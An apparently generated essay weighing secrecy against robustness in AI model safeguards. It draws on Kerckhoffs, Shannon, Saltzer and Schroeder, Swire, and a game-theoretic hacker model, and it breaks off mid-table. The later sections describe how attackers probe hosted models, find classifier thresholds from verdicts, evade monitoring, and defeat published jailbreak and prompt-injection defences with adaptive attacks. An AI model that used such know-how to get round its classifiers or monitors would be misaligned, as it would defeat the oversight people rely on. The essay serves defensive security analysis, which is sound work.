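# Security through obscurity versus robustness in safeguards for AI models

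## Safeguards, secrecy and robustness: the basic notions

A safeguard for an AI model is any technical or organisational measure that keeps the model's capabilities from causing harm. Some safeguards keep working after an attacker has learned all about them, while others depend mainly on outsiders not knowing how or where a system works, which security engineers call security through obscurity. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, though the AI company was opening the model only to a limited number of companies. According to The Next Web, they guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits, although *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that one of them also had access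 as an Anthropic contractor.

The vocabulary for judging such cases comes from military cryptography and the shared computers of the 1970s. Most of it applies easily to AI models, but it is harder to apply to the model file itself.

### The layers around a hosted model

A hosted model runs on servers its developer controls. Users send and receive text over the internet but never have a copy of the model. This arrangement allows six layers of protection, described here in order from the model file on disk to the institutions outside the company.

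1. Weight security protects the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. Encryption, hardened servers and limits on which staff can reach the file exist to stop theft, whether by intruders or by employees.
2. Account and access checks settle who may send requests at all. They keep out strangers, people whom the company has banned and, for a restricted model, everyone who is not on the list.
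3. Refusal training changes the model's own behaviour, by rewarding it during training for declining harmful requests. It stops the person who simply asks. It does less against a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards ought to block.
4. Input and output classifiers are smaller AI systems that read the request on its way in and the answer on its way out, and block whatever looks harmful. They are there for the jailbreaks that get past refusal training.
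5. Monitoring looks across many conversations, often after the fact. Software and staff search the logs for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as one person returning to the same dangerous subject from several accounts, and then close the accounts.
6. Outside oversight, by government institutes, auditors or regulators, is a check on the developer, who may overrate its own safeguards or weaken them when a competitor is close behind.

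Defence in depth is the engineering practice of using several layers of protection so that one failure does not expose everything. It helps only to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons. If they all depend on the same fact staying secret, they can all fail when someone discovers it.

### The enemy knows the system

Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) lists six requirements for a military cipher. The best known is that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another is that correspondents must be able to remember the key, the small secret that sets the system for them, without written notes, and change it when they like. Cryptographers have condensed these requirements into Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except its key.

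Kerckhoffs's reasons were practical. He was thinking of army commanders who share one system indefinitely and cannot change their conventions whenever it suits them, rather than a few people exchanging letters for a while. By "secret" he meant the material part of the system (its tables, code dictionaries and machines), and explicitly not the key. Even without bribed clerks, a code dictionary carried by too many officers could be lost in any engagement that one of them fought in. The need for secrecy therefore more or less confined ciphers to commanders-in-chief, and even theirs were not safe. Kerckhoffs recalls a Spaniard who stole the cipher of the Napoleonic commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Lerida.

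Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's article online, points out that the principle only requires designers to treat the method as public while they are creating it. It doesn't require them to publish the method, though people sometimes read it that way.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon turned the principle into a formal assumption: "the enemy knows the system being used". He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ. The sender picks one of them, Tᵢ, and turns the message M into a cryptogram E = TᵢM. The key is the index i. The enemy knows the whole family and how likely the sender is to pick each member, but does not know i. All the protection comes from the other keys that the sender might have used. A system with only one key has no secrecy, because the enemy can apply the only inverse.

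Shannon assumed that the codebreaker knows which system is in use. Real codebreakers often do not, but he argued that the assumption is safe because it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to find the system out. He also showed that the theory can cover a codebreaker who does not know the design. If the sender may have used any of three types of cipher, the choice of type counts as part of the key.

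Keeping the type of cipher secret adds very little to the enemy's uncertainty. If the three types are equally likely, it adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, whereas the key of a simple substitution cipher, one of 26! orderings of the alphabet, adds about 88 bits. (A large number of possible keys does not by itself make a cipher strong. Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of intercepted English are enough to solve a simple substitution.) A secret design therefore counts as a key, but usually a poor one, because it has few plausible values, is the same for every user, and can be changed only by rebuilding the system.

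Computer engineers needed the same idea once many people shared one machine. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave eight design principles for keeping stored information from unauthorised use. Levchenko's course slides, *Principles* (2017), reproduce the page that contains them. The principle of open design is that protection should not depend on "the ignorance of potential attackers" but on the possession of keys or passwords, which are easier to guard. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without giving anything away, and a sceptical customer can check that the system is good enough for the purpose. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

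Another principle on the same page, fail-safe defaults, explains why the middle layers around an AI model are so hard to get right. Under this principle, a system should deny access by default and list the conditions for permission, because a mistake then tends to shut out a legitimate user, who complains. If a system allows access by default and lists what to refuse, a mistake tends to let things through, and nobody may notice in normal use. An access list for a restricted model denies by default, but refusal training and classifiers have to pick out the exceptions because a general-purpose assistant answers by default.

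### Why a key may be secret

A key is an acceptable secret because it is hard to guess, small and replaceable, and a design usually has none of these properties.

A key of 128 bits drawn at random by a machine has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so its owner can calculate an attacker's chance of guessing it. Nobody can calculate that chance for a design, because the people who build safeguards have read the same papers as the people who attack them and tend to reuse what worked last time. A key is also short enough to store in a chip or in one person's memory, whereas a design spreads through source code, documents, suppliers and former employees. The owner can replace a leaked key by issuing another, but replacing a leaked design may take months, during which the attacker has the plans of the system in use.

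Kerckhoffs was less sure than his modern followers about the advantage of being able to change keys. He called this ability essential but deceptive, and warned armies not to count on it in the confusion of a long campaign. He also noted that once the enemy has solved one dispatch, the enemy can immediately read every further dispatch in the same key. A key is therefore replaceable in practice only if its owner would notice the loss and could carry out the change.

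### Obscurity, robustness and theatre

Judging a safeguard requires some idea of the attacker. A threat model states who the attacker is, what they know, what they can spend and what they want. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) stresses that a threat model should also specify what a system does not protect against. A filter that stops a bored teenager with a free account may fail against a criminal group with a budget, so a company that reports only "our filter works" has not said which kind of attacker it had in mind.

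A robust safeguard remains difficult to defeat even for an informed, adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes methods to suit it instead of giving up when known attacks fail. The definition requires only that attacks be difficult, because no one knows how to build a perfect system. Robustness is a matter of degree and is always relative to a threat model.

A system can have a hidden design and still be robust. Hall and colleagues concede that the intuition behind secrecy is, in a technical sense, correct: if the builders use the best measures available and keep them secret, the attacker may have to spend time finding out what they are. They object to using obscurity as the main protection instead of one measure among many. A footnote on the 1975 page that Levchenko reproduces contains the same distinction. According to the footnote, most people in the field accepted that a mechanism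 should not depend on ignorance, but some, especially those used to military security, still wanted the design kept secret because secrecy could make a break-in harder and, above all, increase the intruder's risk of detection.

A system relies on secrecy if publishing the hidden fact would make an attack easy. Secrecy is an addition to a sound design if publication would save the attacker, for example, a week of preparation but leave the same obstacles in place.

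People have false confidence when they believe they are safer than they are. One source of it is security theatre, which the security writer Bruce Schneier defines in *Beyond Security Theater* as measures that "make people feel more secure without doing anything to actually improve their security". He gives the example of photo-ID checks in office buildings. In a passage from his book *Beyond Fear*, which Popik quotes in *Security Theater*, he says that a good countermeasure can give people the feeling of security in addition to the reality, while theatre gives them only the feeling. Whether an AI safeguard is theatre depends on the particular risk that the developer says it addresses. A measure that does nothing against weapons misuse may still reduce spam, but it becomes theatre when the developer presents it as protection against weapons misuse.

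Security theatre and false confidence can each occur without the other. In *In Praise of Security Theater*, Schneier concedes that theatre does some good when people are more frightened than the facts warrant, because it brings their sense of security closer to the truth. It does harm when it makes people feel safer than they are. A real safeguard can also create false confidence. A classifier that blocks nine attacks in ten is not theatre, but a company has false confidence in it if it releases a dangerous model as if the classifier blocked all ten. Obscurity differs from both, since a hidden weakness can give real protection for as long as it stays hidden.

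### Six secrets

Developers of AI models keep many things secret, and not all of these secrets are keys. The table shows which of the three conditions each of six such secrets meets.

| Secret | Hard to guess? | Small and closely held? | Replaceable after a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Yes, if random | Yes | Yes, in minutes |
| Unlisted web address | Only if random | Small, but it spreads easily | Yes |
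| Hidden system prompt | In part | Small, but in use in every conversation | Yes, in minutes |
| Undisclosed classifier threshold | No | Yes | Yes, within a narrow range |
| Secret test set | Yes, if the pool of questions is large | Yes | Yes, at the cost of new questions |
| Unpublished weights | Yes | Closely held, but a very large file | No |

A simple example is the password, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as a secret string of characters used to authenticate someone's claimed identity. A pet's name is a bad password because it is easy to guess. If a manufacturer sets the same password on every device it ships, that password is part of the design.

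Anyone who has seen a few web addresses that follow a pattern can work out the others. An address that contains a long random string is practically impossible to guess, and it comes close to what Saltzer and Schroeder call a capability, an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to enter. But people paste addresses into messages, and browsers and servers keep them in logs, so even a random address can leak. The sounder remedy is what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation, in which the system checks every access to every object for authority, so that a stranger who finds the address gains nothing by it.

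A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text. If it tells the model to decline a certain subject, someone who reads it learns which subject but still faces the refusal, so keeping the prompt secret was only an extra protection. If it contains a phrase that switches a safeguard off, the safeguard depends on the prompt staying secret, yet the model processes the prompt in every conversation, and users have often got models to repeat their system prompts.

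Many classifiers give each text a score, and the system blocks texts that score above a threshold the operator chooses. If the threshold has a hundred plausible settings, keeping it secret hides less than seven bits of information, which is less than two random letters contain. The operator can change the threshold immediately but not by much, because a lower one blocks more harmless requests and a higher one lets more harmful ones through. The classifier's robustness depends mostly on how well its scores separate harmful text from harmless text, and publishing the threshold does not change that.

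Evaluators keep test questions secret to stop developers from training on them, not to keep intruders out. A model trained on the questions can get a good score without being any safer. Evaluators can still publish the method and scoring rules, as schools publish a syllabus but keep the exam paper secret, and they can write new questions after a leak. If the method is also secret, outsiders have no way to judge the score and may place false confidence in it.

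Unpublished weights resemble a key because nobody is going to guess billions of numbers, and a careful developer lets few people near the file. Unlike a key, however, stolen weights cannot be revoked, which the glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder defines as taking away access that someone previously had. The owner of a leaked password can set a new one, and the old one no longer works. A developer can train a new model, but the thief can still run the stolen one on their own machines, beyond the reach of the developer's account checks, classifiers and monitoring.

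Model weights correspond to the message M in Shannon's scheme, not to the key index i, because they are what needs protecting. Kerckhoffs's principle does not require messages to be public, so it is no argument against keeping weights secret. It applies to the system that protects them. The encryption, permissions and procedures should withstand a thief who has read a full description of them, and secrecy should depend on keys that the company can change, although changing them does not protect weights that someone has already copied. The 1975 principle of separation of privilege suits such a system well, since a lock that needs two keys, held by two people, does not open through a single accident, deception or breach of trust.

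## The case for and against keeping a safeguard's design secret

A developer that keeps its model's weights secret still has to decide what to tell outsiders about its safeguards. It could publish the subjects its classifiers block, the examples it trained them on, the signs that prompt its monitoring staff to check an account, and the record of its own attempts to get past these safeguards. Most security engineers would advise it to publish a good deal of this, because decades of work on software have led them to believe that systems get safer when outsiders can examine them. Whether that holds for a language model depends mainly on what the developer can do about a weakness once somebody has found it.

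### The argument for openness

Hall and colleagues begin their argument against secrecy by claiming that a vulnerability lies in the system and that a published attack only demonstrates it. If the owner persuades a researcher to stay silent, someone else can still break the system, and that person may not contact the owner first.

Outsiders also find flaws that owners miss. Programmers call this the "many eyes" theory, which holds that if enough people look at a program, some of them will easily spot its bugs. The American standards agency NIST relies on it when choosing new encryption methods. It holds competitions in several rounds, in which every entrant must publish a full description of its method and researchers across the field try to break it. Companies then use the winning methods even in products whose wider design they keep secret.

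Finally, secrecy lets owners neglect flaws they know about. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, quote Schneier's recollection that software companies used to deny that bugs existed and did not fix them until researchers began routinely publishing them. Hall and colleagues describe a similar pattern with anonymised data, when companies and public bodies released census records and Netflix viewing histories with the names removed. Experts had doubts early on, but the data holders took the risk seriously only after researchers had publicly identified people in such datasets. Organisations then became more careful, though they could not take back the data already in circulation, and theorists developed differential privacy, a mathematical way of reasoning about how much a release reveals.

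An open system should lose its flaws faster than a hidden one if flaws exist whether or not the design is secret, outsiders find them, and publicity makes owners act. Hall and colleagues, drawing on Schneier's writing on open-source software, add that people must actually study the code and developers must fix bugs promptly. They concede that hiding a design delays attackers, but claim that the gains from scrutiny usually outweigh that delay.

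That claim depends on quantities that hardly anyone has measured. Park and Park know of no rigorous empirical test, and suggest this is partly because nobody can observe what would have happened to a closed system if its owner had opened it. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* also reports a lack of data on attacks that follow disclosure, with one exception. Browne and colleagues found that the total number of exploits grows roughly as the square root of the time since a flaw became public. On that curve, half of the exploits in the first hundred days happen by day 25.

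Because attacks come so early, the timing of publication matters. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes all the details immediately. Coordinated disclosure means telling the owner privately, waiting while they prepare a fix, and then publishing. Most security researchers now favour some staged process like this that ends in publication, because a fix that is ready on the first day covers the period when attacks come fastest.

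AI developers have been slow to adopt such a process. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and that some researchers have been told to redact their findings. Someone who finds a flaw may also not know whom to tell. If a model has memorised private records and can repeat them, that person might go to the developer, the owner of the records or the people described in them, and these parties may want different things.

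### Who looks for the flaws

Park and Park try to prove one part of the argument for openness, that secrecy gives malicious hackers a head start over helpful ones. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Sunoo Park also co-wrote the paper with Hall, so the two works are not independent.

Their players are hackers, and each hacker picks one system to search for flaws. Good hackers report what they find so that the owner can fix it, while bad hackers exploit it or sell it. Searching an open system costs nothing and searching a closed one costs some amount k. Openness here means more than published documentation, because a promise not to sue researchers, or an offer to pay them, also makes a search cheaper. Whoever finds a flaw first "wins" the system. If n hackers search the same system, hacker i wins with probability

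p_i = w(s_i) / [w(s₁) + w(s₂) + … + w(s_n)],

where s_i is the hacker's skill and w is a function that turns more skill into more weight. Two equally skilled hackers win half the time each. If one has three times the weight of the other, the chances are three quarters and one quarter. A hacker who searches alone always wins.

Bad hackers gain more from winning, because a serious flaw can bring them a ransom or a large sale price, whereas a good hacker gets some reputation, the satisfaction of having helped, and perhaps a modest payment. In reality, people don't divide so neatly into good and bad. Park and Park quote an ethical hacker who admits that ten or fifteen years ago, when money was short, selling a flaw would have been hard to resist. In an appendix, they let every hacker decide after discovering a flaw whether to report or exploit it, and show that this game reduces to the original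 one under a condition on how the two rewards vary from person to person.

A hacker chooses the closed system over the open one when V × (p_C − p_O) is greater than k, where V is the reward for winning, p_C and p_O are the chances of winning in the closed and open systems, and k is the cost of searching the closed system. Since V is larger for bad hackers, a smaller advantage in the chance of winning is enough to draw them in. At some skill levels, therefore, a bad hacker searches the closed system while an equally skilled good hacker stays with the open one. The cost mostly drives away the hackers the owner wants to attract, which economists call adverse selection.

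In this example with invented numbers, one good hacker gains 2 from winning and one bad hacker gains 10. They are equally skilled and, unlike the hackers in the paper, each knows whether the other is good or bad. Searching the closed system reduces a hacker's payoff by 3. The table gives the bad hacker's expected payoff first and the good hacker's second.

| | Good hacker searches open system | Good hacker searches closed system |
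|---|---|---|
| **Bad hacker searches open system** | 5, 1 | 10, −1 |
| **Bad hacker searches closed system** | 7, 2 | 2, −2 |

The good hacker would lose money by searching the closed system, whatever the bad hacker does, and so searches the open one. The bad hacker can foresee this and chooses the closed system, because having it alone pays 7 and sharing the open one pays 5. Closing the system has therefore kept away the only person who would have reported its flaw to the owner.

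The result depends on the cost of searching the closed system. If that cost is 6, the bad hacker earns only 4 there and prefers to compete for the open system, where the payoff is still 5. The bad hacker then wins the open system half the time, but nobody searches the closed one, so secrecy has worked. Accordingly, Park and Park prove their result for the two-hacker version of the model only where the bad hacker's reward is at least twice the cost of entry. But if a second good hacker joins the open system, the bad hacker's payoff there falls to 10/3, which is less than 4, and the closed system becomes the better target again.

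The general version has any number of open and closed systems and a random number of hackers, with mean λ. Each hacker has a level of motivation, z, which multiplies the value of whatever system they win. Good and bad hackers with the same skill and motivation now behave identically. Closed systems attract more than their share of bad hackers because only highly motivated people find them worth searching, and high motivation is more common among bad hackers.

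The main theorem applies to any equilibrium, a state in which no hacker would gain by switching plans. Let β be the proportion of bad hackers in the population. If anybody searches closed systems, bad hackers win more than β of the total value won across closed systems and less than β of the total across open ones, however many hackers there are. Because a larger share of fewer discoveries could still be a smaller number, the theorem also compares any single closed system with any single open one. Bad hackers are more likely to win the closed system than the open one, and good hackers are more likely to win the open one. This second result requires that there be enough hackers, and that very high motivation be more common among bad hackers than among good ones by a margin that does not shrink to zero at the top of the range.

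A small number of hackers can be enough. If an average of five hackers search a system, the chance that nobody searches it is below 1%. Park and Park calculated upper bounds on the number needed when one hacker in five is bad. If bad hackers are on average twice as motivated as good ones, the bound ranges from 6 to 28, depending on the cost of entry and the spread of skill. If the averages are nearly equal (2 against 1.9), it ranges from 15 to 4,303. They think the true numbers are probably much lower.

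One of three limits that matter for AI safeguards is that the general version of the proof assumes some hackers are always motivated enough to search a closed system, whatever the cost. An appendix considers the more realistic case in which motivation has a ceiling. The proof then requires the largest possible reward to exceed a certain multiple of the search cost. That multiple is 2.5 if one hacker in five is bad and extreme motivation is half as common among good hackers as among bad ones. In that case, if searching a closed system costs more than 40% of the largest reward, the proof no longer applies, and secrecy may keep both good and bad hackers away.

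Another limit is the assumption that searching an open system takes no effort or resources. The results hold if this is true for some fraction of good hackers, however small, but they do not necessarily hold if everyone needs even a little effort to search. As the number of hackers grows, a system that takes no effort to search draws all of them, whereas one that takes any effort eventually draws only the most motivated. The mix of good and bad hackers then approaches the same limit in open and closed systems, and the advantage of openness may disappear. Park and Park expect their result to hold anyway for realistic numbers of hackers, but they argue for this rather than prove it. A serious study of an AI safeguard does take time and computing power. However, an ordinary user who finds a jailbreak by accident has spent no effort searching for it, and Park and Park use accidental discovery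 to justify the assumption.

Good and bad hackers also face the same cost of entry in the model, which probably makes closed AI systems look better than they are. A rule in the terms of service against probing an AI model mainly deters people who intend to report their findings under their own names. But a developer could also keep a safeguard's design from the public and show it to selected researchers for free, which would attract good hackers without making the search any easier for bad ones.

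The third limit is that the game ends when a hacker finds the flaw. Park and Park count a win by a good hacker as a gain for security because the owner can then fix the flaw, but they do not model the repair.

### When hiding works

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2001) asked why soldiers hide their defences while programmers are advised not to rely on secrecy. His standard example is a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. Hiding the pit works well against a first attack but is nearly useless against repeated ones. A trespasser who sees the leaves give way and jumps clear will step around the pit next time, and one who falls in may survive to tell others where it is or have companions who saw it happen.

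The owner can respond by making each attack resemble a first attack. Digging several pits helps, because a trespasser who knows about one can still fall into another. Filling in some of the old pits between attacks and digging new ones at random helps more, because it makes even a perfect map of last week's pits unreliable.

Unlike a pit, a hidden camera can stay secret through many trespasses, unless the owner publishes the pictures. Swire concluded that secrecy is much more useful for surveillance than for barriers. He developed the model further in a 2004 article. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a blog post on a draft of that article, mentions a variable L for how much an attacker learns from each attack. The variables are only ranked high or low, not given numbers, so the model can show the direction of a factor's effect but not its size.

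In a 2004 message to the Full Disclosure mailing list, Swire explained that computer security often differs from physical security because there are many attacks, and attackers learn from each one and share what they learn. Secrecy should therefore help most where attacks are rare, each attack teaches little, attackers work alone and the defender can keep changing the defense. Firewalls, encryption and packaged software generally do not meet these conditions; for example, an attacker who buys a copy of a program can attack it at home as many times as they like.

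Dave Aitel disagreed with Swire on this point, objecting that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Aitel's *Security & Obscurity* (2004) quotes Swire's reply that this is not so when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker has no continuous access to it. The same distinction applies to two ways of releasing an AI model. People who download a model's weights can run it as often as they need, as Aitel assumed. Users of a hosted model are closer to Swire's case, since the developer can limit their requests or close their accounts.

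Swire disagrees with Park and Park less than it seems. Park and Park treat the effort of searching a closed system as fixed, whereas Swire explains how it falls. Each attack that teaches an attacker something makes the next one easier, and if attackers share what they learn, attacks become easier for all of them. Good researchers may not see what attackers share, so their own searches may stay as hard as before. Secrecy then stops deterring bad hackers but still discourages good ones.

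Swire also warned that owners have reasons for secrecy unrelated to safety. He expected companies with monopoly power, and government agencies that face no market, to hide more than is good for society. In a later paper, summarised in the Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, he separates the security motive from the wish to keep an advantage over competitors. A developer who declines to describe a classifier may have either motive or both, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

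### Whether software's rules carry over to AI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible English, and held back the larger versions for fear of misuse. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from software security. Its critics also drew on that field. The team behind Grover, a fake news generator built for research on fake news, argued that attackers would build their own model anyway, that defenders needed to know the attack, and that security through obscurity does not work.

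Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubt that either side should have borrowed so freely from computer security. They accept that publishing software flaws often helps defenders, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Publication also gives attackers little, since they would have had a good chance of finding the flaw themselves.

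The advice changes when those facts are different. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He admitted that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis suggests their criticism had some merit, because locks all over the world would have had to be changed by hand. Designs for uranium centrifuges are a more extreme case, because they help a country build a bomb but don't help its neighbours protect themselves from one.

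Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI often exploits people's habits instead of code. For example, criminals used an artificial voice to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no software patch can fix. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

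Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about publishing models and research, which differs from publishing a safeguard's design. A description of a classifier does not teach anyone to imitate a voice, for example. Some of their analysis still applies. They point out that knowledge of a defence can become knowledge of how to attack it, and their main example is detectors. When Grover's developers filtered its articles through their own detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many such articles. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. A classifier that guards a chatbot is also a detector, and someone with a private copy could test requests on it without the developer seeing the failed attempts.

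Hall and colleagues favour openness but describe a related difficulty. Many AI systems depend on a numerical measure as a stand-in for what the designers want, and people who know the measure can aim at it directly. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research, where publishing a system's full details does not by itself make the system work less well. They still want outsiders to know the measures, because an analysis that omits them will be seriously incomplete.

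Publishing a safeguard's design most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. Less skilled attackers gain little from a design they cannot understand, and an expert team might work out most of it anyway. A developer that worries mainly about moderately skilled attackers therefore has more reason to withhold details than one that worries about foreign intelligence services.

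### Whether anyone can fix a jailbreak

The case for openness depends on owners being able to act on the flaws reported to them. As another invented example, suppose that 100 safeguards each contain one flaw. With open designs, a good hacker finds the flaw first in 80 cases and a bad hacker in 20. With hidden designs, good and bad hackers each find it first in 30 cases, and nobody finds it in the other 40. Suppose also that attackers eventually hear of any flaw that a good hacker reports and the owner cannot fix.

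Openness is better if developers can fix more than four in five of the flaws that good hackers report, and secrecy is better if they can fix fewer. If developers fix every reported flaw, attackers can exploit 20 of the open safeguards and 30 of the hidden ones. If they can fix only half, attackers can exploit 60 of the open safeguards and 45 of the hidden ones.

The result in this example depends heavily on the 40 undiscovered flaws. If secrecy hid nothing for long, and good and bad hackers each found half of the flaws in the hidden safeguards, openness would still be better even with half of the reported flaws unfixed, leaving attackers 60 flaws to exploit rather than 75. Low fixability therefore favors secrecy only where secrecy keeps flaws undiscovered. The result also depends on the assumption that attackers hear of unfixed flaws. A developer can publish its design and still ask finders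 to keep quiet about any weakness it has not yet repaired, which is the purpose of coordinated disclosure.

A jailbreak is harder to repair than most software bugs. A programmer can usually find and rewrite the code that causes a bug, and the old attack then fails. A model learns to refuse from examples, so there is no line of code to rewrite. The developer can train the model or its classifiers on the reported jailbreak and variations of it, which may well stop the reported version within days. But no test can cover every other wording, and a stricter classifier blocks more harmless requests. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a superficial change would remove a weakness or whether the weakness is fundamental to the system. A single jailbreak looks superficial, but susceptibility to jailbreaks in general looks, so far, fundamental. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion that, for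 this reason, AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security. People who work on dangerous pathogens are more guarded about what they publish than people who work on computer security.

For the developer of a hosted model, distributing a fix is the easier half of the problem. It installs the fix on its own servers and every user has it immediately, which is faster than most software companies can manage. A developer that has released its weights is in the same position as the locksmiths, because it cannot update the copies that other people already hold.

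Software has become a less favorable comparison. Park and Park cite reports from 2026 that AI tools now find vulnerabilities faster than human developers can check and repair them, and that the backlog of unpatched flaws is growing. They think this would strengthen their theorem, because good hackers get discouraged when nobody fixes the flaws they report, and bad hackers have more to gain. That may be true of who finds the flaws first, but the backlog also weakens the assumption that makes good hackers' discoveries useful, which is that the flaws they find get fixed. The theorem does not compare the two effects.

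For a public chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, Swire's conditions give a mixed answer.

| Hiding helps more if... | Does a public chatbot meet the condition? |
|---|---|
| Attacks are few | No. Anyone with an account can try, and try again |
| Attackers learn little from each attack | In part. The reply shows whether an attempt worked, but not always which layer stopped it |
| Attackers do not share what they learn | No. A jailbreak is a piece of text, which anyone can copy |
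| The defender can change the system | Yes for classifiers, thresholds and monitoring rules, but much less for the model's basic weaknesses |

The first and third rows suggest that a hidden barrier will not stay hidden for long on a popular service. The last row is the best argument for secrecy, but it supports only secrets that the developer changes. Altering the classifiers every few weeks gives attackers something new to discover each time, whereas a system left alone for a year gives a large public that long to discover the same secret, even if the design document is confidential.

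Monitoring is the layer most like Swire's camera. A user learns something at once when the system refuses a request, but a user whose conversations an analyst flags may learn nothing until the account is closed, and even then may not learn which conversation was to blame. The developer can keep this advantage by saying that it monitors accounts without publishing the exact patterns it looks for. It loses some of the advantage whenever it describes in detail how it caught someone. Swire took a similar view of Carnivore, an American government system for intercepting email. He thought that security alone probably did not justify opening its code, though other reasons might. One such reason would presumably be a wish to know whom the government was watching.

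## What secrecy adds when the attacker can probe the model

Even if a developer keeps every document about its safeguards secret, outsiders can learn how the safeguards behave by sending many requests to the hosted model and seeing which get through. The value of a secret design depends on how quickly attackers can learn enough this way to make up for not having seen it. Researchers have measured this to some extent, though mostly on academic defences and less often on the products people use.

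### What an attacker may know

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access, such as anyone who has downloaded the model's weights, has the whole model and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the output. An attacker with black-box access and scores cannot see inside the model, but sees how confident the system was in each answer. At the lowest level, which is what an ordinary chatbot user has, the attacker sees only the final text or verdict.

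In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list what a defender might keep from an attacker: the model's architecture and weights, the training method and data, and any random choices the system makes while it runs. They think a convincing threat model must at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and send queries. They also don't consider a defence more robust just because breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

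Outsiders can quickly learn details by querying a safeguard that they would otherwise need internal documents to find. An outsider who already knew how a classifier scores certain texts could find a threshold with a hundred possible settings in seven verdicts, because each well-chosen text rules out half of the remaining settings. Real outsiders do not know the scores and need many more attempts. But they usually want only one text that passes, and they can search for it using the verdicts alone, without understanding how the filter works.

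Attacking a hosted model can take many queries. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a widely used automated attack, takes 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to produce a string of 20 tokens (word fragments). A developer would probably notice an account that sent so many, but other methods need only a few hundred. A limit on requests therefore gives some protection, and the developer can announce the limit without weakening it.

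### Defences that hid the signal

Research on image classifiers had already shown that a defence can look strong because the tests miss its weaknesses. An adversarial example is an image that a classifier mislabels because of a change too small for people to notice. Attackers with white-box access usually find that change by following the gradient. A new defence could defeat such an attack by making the classifier harder to fool, or by making the gradient useless while leaving the classifier as easy to fool as before. Athalye and colleagues named the second effect obfuscated gradients.

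Designers produced it in several ways, often without meaning to. Some added a processing step that has no gradient, such as reducing colours to a few fixed levels. Others altered the image at random, so the gradient from one run misled the attacker on the next. Others processed the image so many times that the gradient shrank to nothing or became too large to use.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand white-box attackers, and none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. By estimating those gradients, the researchers defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. One defence resized and padded images at random. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and considered a stronger one computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran a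 stronger attack and reduced the accuracy to zero. They also reduced the accuracy of another defence, PixelDefend, from a claimed 46% to 9%.

The two defences that did not hide the gradient performed as claimed. The better one still classified 47% of altered images correctly. Its designers had trained the classifier to resist fresh attacks generated throughout the training process.

An attacker who can see inside a system should do at least as well as one who cannot. The opposite result is a warning sign from this work that is useful well beyond images. The designers' white-box attack on a defence called thermometer encoding left accuracy at 80%, but altered images made on a different model cut it to 67%. The defence had obstructed one method of attack more than it had strengthened the classifier, and the attack that Athalye and colleagues designed for it cut accuracy to 30%.

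The random choices resemble a key, because the system draws them afresh each time and nobody can leak them in advance. The designers of one set of image transformations thought it crucial that attackers did not know these choices, but Athalye and colleagues' attack succeeded every time. Random choices protect less than a key does because a single altered picture can fool a classifier under almost any of them, whereas decrypting a message with the wrong key produces nonsense. In the test of random resizing, the attack succeeded every time even when the researchers counted a success only if the picture fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. They conceded in a footnote that one of the image transformations might be stronger against an attacker without complete information about the process.

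### Twelve defences for language models

Carlini also worked on the 2025 study, which tested 12 published defences for language models. Some target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in material the model reads for a user, such as an email, so that the model acts for the attacker. Most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but typically against a fixed list of old attacks or a generic automated attack.

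Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence. They used gradients, a search program that kept and varied its most promising attempts, and a language model that they trained on its own successful attacks. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

| Defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
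|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Make the user's own request stand out from other text | Above 95% for both |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt chosen by optimisation | 98% |
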